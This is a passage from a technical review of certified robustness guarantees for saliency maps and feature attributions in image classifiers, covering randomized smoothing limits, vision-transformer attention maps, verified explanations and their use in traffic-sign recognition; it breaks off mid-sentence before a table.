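The proof contains a wrong step, and a simple counterexample shows that the theorem is also false. The theorem is supposed to hold for any base map, including one that ranks pixel 1 first if the image's mean value is above a threshold and pixel 2 first otherwise. Let k be 1, and give the top position a score of 1 and all others 0.

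Averaging 150,528 values leaves noise in the mean with a standard deviation of only 0.1/388 ≈ 0.00026. Suppose the original image's mean is four standard deviations, or 0.00103, above the threshold. Pixel 1 then ranks first in 99.997% of the noisy copies. This gives t ≈ 4.5, above 3.12, so the published theorem certifies pixel 1 against every change of up to 0.031. But darkening every value by slightly more than 0.00103, about a quarter of a grey level, takes the mean below the threshold and makes pixel 2 rank first.

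Real saliency maps don't depend on average brightness in this way and may be quite stable in practice. The overlaps measured on VOC2007 are still valid measurements. But the guarantee fails, because the proof uses no information about the network, so the guarantee would have to hold for every base map.

### No choice of noise avoids the loss

The same construction limits smoothing in general. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses a classifier that compares the sum of all n pixel values with a threshold. Changing every value by ε moves the sum by nε, while independent noise with standard deviation σ moves it by only about σ√n. The label can therefore flip once ε reaches a few times σ/√n.

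Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of noisy copies that get the most common and the second most common label. For the family of noise distributions that Liu and colleagues later used, Kumar and colleagues prove that no certificate based on these two shares can have an ℓ∞ radius above

(2σ/√n) · (√ln(1/(1 − p₁)) + √ln(1/p₂)).

With σ = 0.1, n = 150,528, p₁ = 0.999 and p₂ = 0.001, the certified radius is 0.0027. For a radius of 0.031, the share of noisy copies with any other label would have to be about e^−900, which is too small to confirm by sampling.

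Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption that the noise is independent for each value. If a noise distribution certifies every possible classifier against ℓ∞ changes of up to ε, its average variance per value must be at least

(ε²n/800) · (1 − δ)/δ²,

where δ is the lead in shares above which the guarantee applies.

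The proof uses perturbations that change values by +ε or −ε. Each is small in the ℓ∞ norm but can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√n, and at least n/2 of them can be at right angles to each other. The noise must be spread widely along each of these directions to hide the perturbation. By the Pythagorean theorem, the noise's squared lengths along these directions add up.

For ε = 0.031 and δ = 0.5, the formula requires a standard deviation of at least 0.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Blum and colleagues didn't try to optimise the constant, and known methods need far more noise than this minimum. A Gaussian certificate with shares of 75% and 25% would need a standard deviation of about 18 for a photograph and 3.9 for a 48×48-pixel traffic sign, enough to make either image unrecognisable.

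Liu and colleagues criticised Sparsified SmoothGrad for losing a factor of √n in the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞. Blum and colleagues had already shown that this conversion is nearly the best that smoothing can do. The shape of the noise can still affect the constant factor. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) identifies the shapes that give the largest certified radii for images whose label has only a slight majority.

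A classifier might get around this limit by tolerating more noise at higher resolution, because neighbouring pixels in a sharper image carry much of the same information. If σ could grow in proportion to √n without changing the shares, the ℓ∞ radius would stay the same. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 pixels. With σ = 0.12, the certified radii increased with resolution, even for norms normally affected by the loss.

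People usually use high-resolution images for harder tasks. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values, so its ℓ∞ radius was smaller by a factor of nearly seven. Changing the noise distribution didn't help either, because the share of correctly labelled noisy copies depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

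*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a limit with a factor of 1/√n even for ℓ2 radii, but for Gaussian noise the limit stays at about 5σ for an image of any size. The limit is 5/√n times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise that radius is roughly σ√n, so the factors of √n cancel.

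All these limits apply to proofs that treat the network as a black box. CORGI uses the network's weights, so it can certify an ℓ∞ radius without being subject to them, but its bounds loosen as the network gets deeper.

### Attention maps of vision transformers

In a vision transformer, the attention weights apply to patches of the image, so they can serve as a saliency map. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted the divergence argument to such maps in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*. They call a transformer faithful if, for all perturbations up to a radius R, the top-k overlap stays above a chosen level and the distribution of predicted labels hardly changes. This definition requires only stability, so a transformer can meet it even if its map doesn't show what the model relied on.

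Denoised diffusion smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image, then removes most of it with a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct images from noise. The transformer receives the cleaned image, so it doesn't need retraining on noisy images. The denoiser doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it only processes the image after the noise is added.

If the map and the label distribution tolerate a divergence of t, the ℓ2 guarantee holds for

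R = σ · √(2t/α).

For ℓ∞ perturbations, Hu and colleagues replace t with t/n, which includes the factor that Liu and colleagues left out. This should divide the radius by √n, but both their text and their algorithm divide it by n. The certificate is still valid, but for an image with 150,528 values the reported radius is 388 times smaller than necessary.

By default, the noise has a standard deviation of 8/255, and the ℓ∞ attack may change each value by up to the same amount. A certificate for that attack would need t above 75,000. Even if 99.9% of the noisy copies get one label and 0.1% get another, the label is guaranteed only up to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0002, 150 times smaller than the attack. The maps' good scores under attack are therefore evidence of practical stability but are not a test of the guarantee.

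Hu and colleagues tested the certified region separately. Their attacks succeeded on 23% of the images at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 64% at twice that radius, which they take as a sign that the bound is tight. But they counted an attack as successful if it changed the label, so the test doesn't measure how tight the bound is for the saliency map.

In *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the original work. They examined only the ℓ2 case and checked two theorems, neither of which they could verify as printed. The theorem about labels allows the divergence to equal the tolerated limit, but two labels can tie at that limit, so they require the divergence to be strictly smaller.

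The proof of the top-k overlap theorem is more confusing. It minimizes the divergence over maps that keep the required overlap, when it should minimize over maps that lose it. Kurek and colleagues replaced this part with the formula for t from Liu and colleagues, which the error in the noise bound does not affect. The original formula also appears to be correct despite the misprinted condition, because it gives the smallest divergence that loses the overlap when measured in the opposite direction, from the old map to the new one.

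The restated theorem has a misprint of its own. It requires σ² to be at most the larger of two values, which is true even when no noise is added. The proof in the appendix correctly requires σ² to be greater than both.

Kurek and colleagues attacked 4,276 ImageNet photographs and compared the maps with outlines of the objects. Smoothing increased the share of correctly classified pixels from 73% to 77% for Transformer Attribution, the map method that Hu and colleagues had used. The original paper reports an increase from 73% to 76%. On DeiT, another vision transformer, smoothing raised the share from 68% to 79% for the same method but lowered it from 66% to 60% for raw attention maps.

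The scores for the other map methods often didn't match. In the original table, they rise from one method to the next in equal steps of 0.01 or 0.02, and the pattern repeats for all three transformers with two exceptions. Measured scores are rarely that regular. Kurek and colleagues asked for the code behind the table but never received it, so their own scores are better evidence.

Smoothing also increased the running time for the photographs from about one hour to ten, even with only two noisy copies per image. A certificate needs many more copies to estimate the average map. Hu and colleagues suggest 100,000 as an example, which would take nearly nine hours per image at their speed of 0.32 seconds per copy.

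## Whether a stable map is a correct one

A program that highlights the centre of every image has an unlimited certified radius, because no perturbation can change its map, but the map contains no information about the classifier. Real maps can come close to this. In tests by Anani and colleagues, some of the most certifiable gradient maps located objects no better than chance.

A map that never changes can be wrong, but it can also be correct. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the gradient map is the same for every image and describes the classifier exactly. A certified radius alone therefore can't show whether a map is faithful.

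### What smoothing does to a map

Averaging over noise stabilises a map by mixing in the network's behaviour on other images. In the two-pixel network from the section on gradient maps, the first ReLU contributes (6, 8) to the gradient when it is on, and the second contributes (5, −12). Only the first is on at the original image. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2, the first ReLU is on in 84% of the noisy copies and the second in 31%. The averaged gradient is

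0.84·(6, 8) + 0.31·(5, −12) ≈ (6.6, 3.0),

which makes the first pixel more important instead of the second. Under very strong noise, each ReLU is on in about half of the copies whatever the image, and the map approaches (5.5, −2) for every image. Enough smoothing thus turns this gradient map into a constant.

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, derived bounds for both sides of this trade-off. They use "stability" to mean that networks trained on slightly different data produce similar maps, not that a map resists attack. Their fidelity error, the distance between the smoothed map and the original gradient map, is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the network's weights. This bound grows with σ, while their bound on the stability error shrinks. Because both are upper bounds, they don't prove that more smoothing must reduce fidelity,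 but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the measured fidelity error rose and the stability error fell as σ grew.

Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. The 500 highest-scoring pixels in each network's gradient map shared only 6% of their union. Smoothing the maps with noise whose standard deviation was 15% of the pixel range raised this overlap to 12%, and for Grad-CAM it rose from 11% to 16%. If the two networks rely on different pixels, some of the remaining difference between their maps is correct.

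Distance from the plain gradient is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because the plain gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image. A map that covers a wider neighbourhood of the image may better show what the network relies on. Ye and Farnia recommend favouring fidelity when investigating a misclassification and stability when looking for patterns in the data. An engineer checking a traffic-sign network is usually investigating a misclassification.

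Tan and Tian (2023) make a more general argument in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*. They prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model's explanations are already robust. For other models, composing the model with a kernel makes the explanations strictly more robust but less faithful.

Gaussian smoothing fits this description, since the average of the gradients is the gradient of the averaged score. The map (6.6, 3.0) is the exact gradient map of the smoothed network, and it is unfaithful only if the engineer deploys the original network. Deploying the smoothed network would make the map faithful, but each prediction would need many noisy copies of the image, and accuracy might fall.

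How much a classifier's robustness stabilises its saliency map depends on what "robust" means. Levine and colleagues found on MNIST that training a network to keep its label under attack barely stabilises its map. For the map to be stable, the score's derivatives must also change slowly as the input changes.

### When the map ought to change

If a perturbation changes what the network computes, a correct map should change too. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual tests don't account for this, so weaknesses of the network show up as faults in the map. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when the uniform noise was up to 0.05, and 85% when it was up to 0.06.

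They propose comparing maps only between images that the network also treats as similar. An image x′ counts as similar to x if

|F_y(x) − F_y(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ,

where F_y is the score of the predicted class. A map method's robustness is then the average distance between the map of x and the maps of such images. To produce the images, Kiourti and colleagues train a generative network separately for each x.

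Kiourti and colleagues tested the measure on pairs of networks, one well trained and one barely trained (83.9% and 56.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10). An older measure, which compares maps across nearby training images, ranked the map methods differently for the two networks. The new measure ranked them the same way for both, which they take as evidence that it assesses the method rather than the network. But the measure uses raw distances, so a method that produces larger scores could rank last on every network for that reason alone.

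Their results also suggest a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients was less robust and had higher fidelity. Fidelity here means the correlation between the total score of a group of pixels and the drop in the class score when neutral values replace those pixels, which differs from Ye and Farnia's definition.

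The experiment's training penalty, as printed, is zero when the class score drops by δ or more and positive for smaller drops, so it pushes the generated images away from the similarity that the definition requires.

A deeper problem is that two images can have the same score for different reasons. In the two-pixel network, moving the image from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.593, 0.430) leaves the score at 2. Just beyond that point the second ReLU switches on, and the gradient jumps to (11, −4). Both maps are correct, yet Kiourti and colleagues' measure would treat the images as similar and penalize the map for changing. The objection therefore applies to cases that the test based on it misses. A CAM can also change correctly when a perturbation moves part of the class score to another region without changing the total.

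### What a certificate still excludes

Defenders of certificates can reply that the cause of the instability doesn't matter to someone worried about tampering. If a proof covers the top 15 positions, no attacker who stays within the radius can change them, whether the attack exploits the map method or the network. This reply is correct for manipulation of the image. A CAM's scores are the positions' contributions to the network's class score, so its certificate also proves that the same 15 positions contribute most to that score everywhere within the radius. For a noise-averaged map, the proof shows only that the same 15 positions rank highest in the average.

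The reply doesn't show that a larger radius means a better explanation. A certificate guarantees that a map is stable whether the map is correct or misleading, so it would also cover the maps of the network that Piland and colleagues retrained to highlight the image border. Choosing a map method by its certified radius can favour methods that miss real changes in the network. A small radius may also correctly indicate that the network's computation is unstable, in which case smoothing the map would only hide the instability.

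### A classifier with four patches

Other guarantees link the highlighted pixels to the label. A small classifier shows how these guarantees differ from a certified top-k set. The input image has four patches with brightnesses A, B, C and D, all equal to 0.5, and the classifier returns "no entry" if the score 8A − 6B − 4C + 4D is positive.

| Patch | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
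| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | −6 | −3 |
| C | −4 | −2 |
| D | 4 | 2 |

The score is 1, so the label is "no entry". A gradient map ranks the patches by the size of their weights, which puts A and B on top. The weights never change, so this top-2 set has an unlimited certified radius.

### Revealing more of the image

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) ask whether the label stays the same when the classifier receives more of the image than the explanation contains. In their example, a vision transformer labels a photograph "goldfish" when it receives only the 25% of the image that the explanation ranks highest. Adding one more patch changes the label to "axolotl".

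An explanation here is a mask that keeps some patches and sets the rest to zero. Xue and colleagues define these properties:

- The explanation is consistent if the masked image gets the same label as the full image.
- It is stable if revealing any further patches, in any combination, leaves the masked image's label unchanged.
- It is incrementally stable with radius r if this holds for up to r further patches.
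- It is decrementally stable with radius r if hiding up to r patches outside the explanation leaves the label unchanged, starting from the full image.

In the four-patch classifier, the mask {A, B} gives a score of 4 − 3 = 1 and is consistent. Revealing C lowers the score to −1 and changes the label, so the explanation isn't incrementally stable even for one patch, although the top-2 set has an unlimited radius. The mask {A, D} is stable because its score of 6 stays positive after revealing B (3), C (4) or both (1). A mask that keeps the whole image is always stable, so the property is informative only for small masks.

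Checking every combination takes too long. If an explanation keeps 16 of 64 patches, there are 2⁴⁸ ways to reveal others. Xue and colleagues therefore replace the classifier with a smoothed one that hides patches at random. Each patch stays visible with probability λ, and the smoothed classifier averages the class probabilities over the random masks. Revealing one more patch matters only when the random mask keeps it, and then changes a probability by at most 1. Each average can therefore change by at most λ per patch. The lead of the top class over the runner-up shrinks by at most 2λ per patch, which gives the radius

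r = (g_A − g_B) / (2λ),

where g_A and g_B are the two highest averaged probabilities. For incremental stability they come from the masked image, and for decremental stability from the full one. With λ = 1/4 and probabilities of 0.85 and 0.10, r is 1.5, which covers one patch.

This proof doesn't require the random choices for different patches to be independent, so Xue and colleagues use 64 coordinated masks in which each patch is visible equally often. Averaging over all 64 gives the exact result, so the proof needs no confidence level.

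The radii are small. Even a lead of 1 gives a radius of only two patches at λ = 1/4 and four at λ = 1/8. Lowering λ increases the radius but also removes much of what the classifier needs. If an explanation keeps 16 patches, λ = 1/4 leaves four visible on average. On ImageNet, accuracy fell as λ decreased, and it fell more for a ResNet-50 than for a vision transformer. Attacks on the transformer often had to change up to half of the patches before the label changed, which suggests that the certificates are very conservative.

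### Counting the reveals that keep the label

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement that every combination keep the label. They define the stability rate τ_r as the fraction of ways to reveal up to r more patches that leave the label unchanged. For the mask {A, B}, there are three ways to reveal up to one more patch: none, C or D. Only C changes the label, so τ₁ is 2/3. Allowing up to two patches adds a fourth way, revealing both, which keeps the label, so τ₂ is 3/4. Unlike an ordinary robustness guarantee, the rate can rise as the radius r grows.

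Their certification algorithm works on the original classifier:

1. Draw N masks at random from all those that reveal up to r further patches.
2. Run the classifier on each masked image.
3. Report the share that gets the same label as the explanation alone.

By Hoeffding's inequality, this share lies within ε of τ_r with probability 1 − d if N is at least ln(2/d)/(2ε²). Estimating τ_r to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 masks, regardless of image size.

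Jin and colleagues also offer a test that takes less computation, which they describe as certifying hard stability, meaning that no reveal changes the label. If the label stays the same for all of ln(d)/ln(1 − ε) sampled masks, then with confidence 1 − d, at most a share ε of all masks would change it. For ε = 5% and 95% confidence, 59 masks are enough. But this doesn't prove hard stability. If an explanation keeps 49 of 196 patches, there are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three more, and 59 random draws would almost certainly miss a single harmful one that an attacker could search for.

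The effect of small changes is also hard to see at large radii. For the same explanation, about 93% of the ways to reveal up to ten patches involve exactly ten, so τ₁₀ barely reflects the effect of revealing one or two.

The rate is more useful than the earlier certificates for comparing map methods, because those certificates cover at most 1/(2λ) patches, while the rate remains informative for much larger changes. On vision models, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on masked images, had higher rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than a random choice of patches. Smoothing with λ of at least 0.5 generally improved the rates and reduced accuracy less than the heavy smoothing that the earlier certificates need.

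Both guarantees start from one fixed mask. A slightly different image may get a different mask, so neither guarantee replaces a certified top-k set. Incremental stability and the stability rate also don't require consistency. A mask that reliably produces the wrong label would pass, so an engineer has to check the label of the masked image separately.

### Pixels that fix the label

Verified explanations do not involve blanking out parts of the image. A set E of pixels is a robust explanation if the label stays the same whenever the pixels in E keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most ε. E is optimal if removing any pixel from it would break this guarantee.

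With ε = 0.1, the four patches can change the score by up to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. If A and B stay fixed, C and D can lower the score by at most 0.8, which leaves it positive, so {A, B} is a robust explanation. It is optimal because freeing either patch would allow a loss of more than 1. At ε = 0.2, fixing A and B is no longer enough, although they are still the top-2 set. At ε = 0.04, the four patches together can't lower the score by 1, so the optimal explanation is empty. In general, the optimal explanation is empty at any ε within the label's own certified radius.

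Algorithms usually find such a set by testing one pixel at a time. They free the pixel together with those already found harmless, then use a verifier to check whether the label can change. If the label can't change, the pixel stays free. Otherwise it becomes part of the explanation. The result depends on the order. Testing A first frees it and leaves {B, C, D}, which has three patches and omits the most important one. This set is also optimal, but only in the sense that no single pixel is superfluous.

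In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) measured the effect of the order using a ten-class version of GTSRB. For a network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and ε = 0.1, replacing an older ordering with their own reduced the average explanation from 852 pixels to 287. Their algorithm first tests pixels in groups and reuses earlier results, which reduced the time per image from 688 seconds to 30.

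On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time on a pixel, and the procedure then keeps that pixel in the explanation even though it may be irrelevant. For a network with 230,000 ReLUs and MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, the standard procedure took about four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. It didn't find a label change for any of the 452, so it is unknown how many of them are relevant.

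De Palma and colleagues therefore separate the unresolved pixels from those shown to allow a label change when released. They leave the unresolved pixels free while testing the others, which makes label changes easier to find. Averaged over only three images, the method took 74 minutes per image and gave an explanation of 457 pixels, with a label change found for 207 and about 249 unresolved. The proof that the full set suffices is as strong as before, but the set covers more than half of the image, so the explanation is coarse.

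A verifier can also give each pixel a score. In *Don't Lie to Me!*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2023) compute an upper bound on how far another class can overtake the predicted one when every pixel may change. They then hold a group of pixels fixed, compute the bound again and use the drop as the group's importance. If the second bound is below zero, fixing that group provably keeps the label. The importance score has no such guarantee, because it is the difference between two upper bounds. If the true values are 1.2 and 0.4 but the bounds are 2.0 and 0.5, the score is 1.5 instead of 0.8.

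Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, reverse which pixels may change. For a "stop" sign, a user names a dangerous alternative such as "60 kph". Their method, ViTaX, ranks the input features by the size of the alternative's derivative. It then finds the longest initial part of this ranking whose features can all change by up to ε, with everything else fixed, without the alternative overtaking "stop". On GTSRB, ViTaX selected 31 features on average in 47 seconds, while VeriX, a method that looks for sufficient pixels, selected 765 in 1,536 seconds.

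ViTaX produces a different kind of explanation, so the smaller number doesn't make it better. In the four-patch classifier at ε = 0.1, ViTaX would select A, because changing A alone can't alter the label but changing A and B can. The set {C, D} meets the same guarantee. The claim that A matters comes from the derivative ranking, which nobody has verified. Wang and colleagues describe the selected set as minimal, but the algorithm returns the largest part of the ranking that meets the guarantee, so a more robust network gets a larger set. They also tested whether the selected features suffice, by keeping them fixed and replacing the rest with pieces of images from the dangerous class. The network avoided switching to that class in 70% of trials with ViTaX's features, compared with 93% with VeriX's.

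## What the certificates can do in traffic-sign recognition

A network can label a traffic sign correctly for a bad reason, such as the trees that usually stand behind signs of that type. Engineers use heatmaps to check for this. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares many networks on the TS-1M dataset and includes Grad-CAM heatmaps of sample images. The maps for strong convolutional networks such as ResNet101 consistently highlighted the digits, shapes and outlines of symbols.

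These details matter because many signs are nearly identical. The "30" and "80" speed limit signs share the circle, the colours and the zero. According to *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026), a network can easily locate two signs of similar colour but different shape and still confuse their classes. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reports that some modern cars have misread signs, including one where someone had altered the digit 3.

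A certificate extends the engineer's check from one image to all images within a certain radius of it. How useful this is depends on whether engineers use the map to validate a network before release, to monitor it in the vehicle or to investigate an incident.

### Validation before release

Engineers who validate a network have days or weeks, so speed hardly matters. At about one minute per image, CORGI would need nearly nine days to process the 12,630 images in the GTSRB test set on one computer, or less if several shared the work. The pixel-by-pixel certificates of Anani and colleagues need 100 noisy copies of each image. For CAM maps, that means about 1.3 million forward passes for the whole test set, which would take 23 minutes at the speed Cohen and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 on photographs.

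Network size is a greater obstacle. CORGI performs well only on networks far smaller than ResNet101. If the engineers used randomized smoothing instead, they would have to check an averaged saliency map rather than the network's own.

The radius should also cover the differences between the test images and the images the vehicle will encounter. Gu and colleagues certified changes of less than a quarter of a grey level for their "no entry" sign, but two frames from a moving car can differ by many levels in most pixels.

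Engineers could ask for a weaker guarantee if they only want to know whether the network relies on the sign or on its background. They would need to prove that no background position enters the top k, but positions on the sign could swap ranks. CORGI's limits would prove this if at least k positions on the sign had lower limits above every upper limit in the background.

In the nine-position map, suppose the sign covers A, B, D and E. The third-highest score on the sign is D's 6.0, and the highest in the background is G's 3.0. The background therefore stays out of the top 3 as long as no score changes by more than 1.5. This limit is six times the 0.25 limit for keeping exactly the same top-3 set.

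This guarantee wouldn't help with signs that look alike, because the map would have to separate one part of the sign from another. The last feature maps of a standard ResNet have only 7×7 positions. If a speed-limit sign fills the image, the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 take up roughly one column of the map, so even a perfectly stable map could hardly show whether the network used them.

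### A monitor in the vehicle

A monitor has to finish before the vehicle acts on the label. Suppose the camera delivers 30 images per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each. The table uses the speed Cohen and colleagues measured, about 900 forward passes per second, for every method except CORGI.

| Method | Work per image | Time | Multiple of 33 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel certificates for CAM | 100 forward passes | 0.11 s | 3 |
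| Sparsified SmoothGrad | 8,192 forward and backward passes | more than 9 s | more than 270 |
| CORGI | about 14 runs of CNN-Cert | about 60 s | 1,800 |
| Pixel certificates for RISE | 600,000 forward passes | 11 min | 20,000 |

The measurements date from 2019, and images of signs can be much smaller than the photographs Cohen and colleagues used, so pixel certificates for CAM could probably run in real time today. The other methods would need to become hundreds or thousands of times faster.

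Even a fast certificate would cover only the saliency map, while the vehicle acts on the label. Monitoring the map would be useful if attacks that change the label also left visible traces in the map. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection*, using GTSRB and a small convolutional network with 90% accuracy on 32×32-pixel images.

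Their detector, NoiseCAM, combines two relatives of Grad-CAM. One gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, and the other weights every position separately. NoiseCAM subtracts the second set of weights from the first, on the theory that the remainder mostly reflects the perturbation, and condenses the resulting map into one score. It raises an alarm if this score is above the median score of images with Gaussian noise, so it will raise false alarms on about half of such images.

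The attack changed each pixel value by 0.01 to 0.10, or about 2.5 to 25 grey levels. At the higher strengths, it changed the label of more than 90% of the images the network had classified correctly.

| | Weakest attack (0.01) | Strongest attack (0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images that raised an alarm | 45% | 32% |
| Alarms that were correct | 52% | 55% |
| Harmless images that raised an alarm (calculated) | 42% | 26% |

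The last row assumes equal numbers of attacked and harmless images, which fits the published figures. The detector's overall accuracy across both kinds of image was about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The abstract wrongly describes this figure as the share of attacked images the method identified. In a separate test, accuracy was only 44%, and attacked images tended to get lower scores than harmless ones.

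On the road, attacks would be much rarer than in the experiment. If an attacker had altered one sign in 1,000, a detector checking 100,000 signs would catch about 45 of the 100 altered signs and raise about 42,000 false alarms.

A simpler detector that used the network's confidence caught more than 90% of attacked images. Its overall accuracy was 57% to 67%. Pan and colleagues describe this as lower than the accuracy of the heatmap detectors, but their figures show that it was higher. The simpler detector would still be impractical, because these figures imply false alarms on more than half of the harmless images.

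The example maps help explain why NoiseCAM failed. After a successful attack, the maps still highlighted the sign, though somewhat less strongly. An attack can therefore change the label without moving the map, and a certificate for the map doesn't protect against that. Pan and colleagues tested only one small network and no certified maps, so their results don't rule out a better detector. But it would have to work for all types of sign, and NoiseCAM did much better on "no passing" signs than on "road work" signs.

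*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smoothed classifier can also produce a valid certificate for an adversarial image. A large radius is therefore not evidence that the label is correct.

### Investigation after an incident

An investigator can spend days on a single image, so even CORGI's running time would be acceptable. The saliency map has to describe the network the vehicle used, however large it is, so the investigator can't use an averaged map unless the vehicle used the smoothed network.

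If the vehicle stored the exact pixel values, the investigator can recompute the saliency map and doesn't need a certificate. A certificate would help if the recorder had compressed the image, because the stored values would then differ slightly from those the network received. But compression can change values by several grey levels, so a certified radius below one grey level would be too small.

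The robust explanations from the previous section, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls sufficient explanations, are more useful for networks small enough to verify because they identify pixels that provably determine the label. If a sticker's pixels form such an explanation for the wrong label, the investigator knows that small changes elsewhere in the image could not have prevented the error.

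### Stickers, brightness and rotation

Most certificates for saliency maps cover tiny changes to pixel values, but real changes to a sign are usually large. The table compares several changes to a 48×48 image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Change | Largest change to one value | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of CORGI's certificate for the "no entry" sign | 0.0009 | 0.075 |
| Limit of the pixel certificates at default settings | 0.10 | 0.10 |
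| One pixel turns from pure red to pure green | 1 | 1.4 |
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| A sticker changes all values in 5% of the image by 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.3 |

Even a one-pixel change can be dangerous. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard image in which turning one pixel green made a network classify a red traffic light as green. The sticker and the brightness change are more than 80 times as large as the largest change either certificate covers.

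For brightness and similar changes, *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certifies the label against the change itself instead of a norm. Adding one amount to every value and then another is the same as adding their sum, so the method can smooth the classifier with random brightness changes instead of separate noise for each pixel. The familiar radius σ·Φ⁻¹(s) then limits the brightness change. If the random changes have a standard deviation σ of 0.4 and 84% of the copies get the same label, the label is safe for brightness changes of up to 0.4. This limit doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because the brightness change is a single number.

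Rotation is harder. Rotating an image means interpolating between pixels, so two successive rotations don't give quite the same image as one. Li, Weber and colleagues therefore certify a finite number of angles and bound how much the image can differ at the angles in between. They report these accuracies for 500 ImageNet photographs:

| Change | Ordinary network under attack | Smoothed network without attack | Correct and certified |
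|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 18% | 72% | 70% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 8% | 59% | 52% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 37% | 46% | 30% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 50% | 51% | 26% |

Without an attack, the ordinary network labelled 74% of the photographs correctly. Obtaining the certificates reduced accuracy only slightly for brightness but a lot for rotation and scaling. Under the scaling attacks that Li, Weber and colleagues tried, the ordinary network did better than the smoothed one, which labelled 36% correctly. Certification took between 200 and 2,000 seconds per photograph, which is practical before release but not in the vehicle.

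*TSS* certifies labels, not heatmaps, but its brightness method should also work for heatmaps, because the smoothing theorem of Levine and colleagues holds for any score between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.4 and the usual threshold of 75%, a pixel certified as important would keep its majority for brightness changes of up to 0.27, or 69 grey levels. This assumes that no pixel values reach black or white. Strong glare violates this by turning part of the sign white, which erases the details there.

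If a sign rotates, a correct saliency map should rotate with it, so its most important pixels will be in different places. A fixed top-k set is therefore the wrong property to certify for rotation. A useful certificate would have to compare the original map with the new map rotated back to the original orientation.

Huang, Chu and colleagues (2025) apply transformation certificates to driving in *COMMIT*. They certify systems that detect the car ahead from a camera, a laser scanner or both, in 62 simulated scenes. The car may turn by up to 30 degrees either way. For each scene, they divide this range into 600 intervals and run the system on 1,000 noisy copies in each. The camera images are only 64×87 pixels. They suggest doing the certification before deployment.

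Huang and colleagues could guarantee that one combined system would detect the car in every scene, but they couldn't guarantee in any scene that the predicted position would overlap sufficiently with the true one. For another combined system, they could guarantee detection in only 50% of the scenes and sufficient overlap in 53%. The results depend on an assumption about how the image changes within each small interval, which the team checked experimentally but didn't prove. Certifying a traffic-sign network in the same way would require a simulator that can render the sign at every angle.

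### Finding the altered patches

Stickers change a small area by a large amount, so a guarantee should hold for any change to a limited number of patches. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) provides such a guarantee for explanations. Most certificates for saliency maps rule out attacks that change the map while keeping the label. EnsembleSHAP instead addresses an attacker who changes the label and tries to hide the altered patches by giving them low scores in the explanation.

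The method works only for ensembles that classify many copies of an image, each showing a random selection of k patches, and return the most common label. If the image has d patches, the score of patch i for the winning label is

α_i = (1/d) · P(a copy gets this label, given that patch i is visible).

The copies already exist, so computing the scores takes almost no extra time. If the original label leads another label by a share Δ of the copies, an attacker must change the result for at least a share Δ/2 of the copies to make the other label win. Each of these copies must show at least one altered patch, so the total score of the altered patches for the new label rises by at least Δ/(2k). If this increase is spread over only a few patches, some of them must rank high.

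For example, an image might be divided into ten patches, and the classifier might label ten copies that each show only one patch. Suppose it labels eight copies "30" and two "80". An attacker who wants "80" to win must alter at least four of the eight "30" patches. If four are altered, they and the two original "80" patches share the highest score. A list of the top six patches then contains all four altered ones, and a list of the top five contains at least three.

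Wang and Jia tested this on images of 224×224 pixels, divided into patches of 14×14 pixels. They used 10,000 copies per image, each showing 5% of the patches, and listed the 5% of patches with the highest scores. The table gives the average share of altered patches that the list must contain if the attack changed the label:

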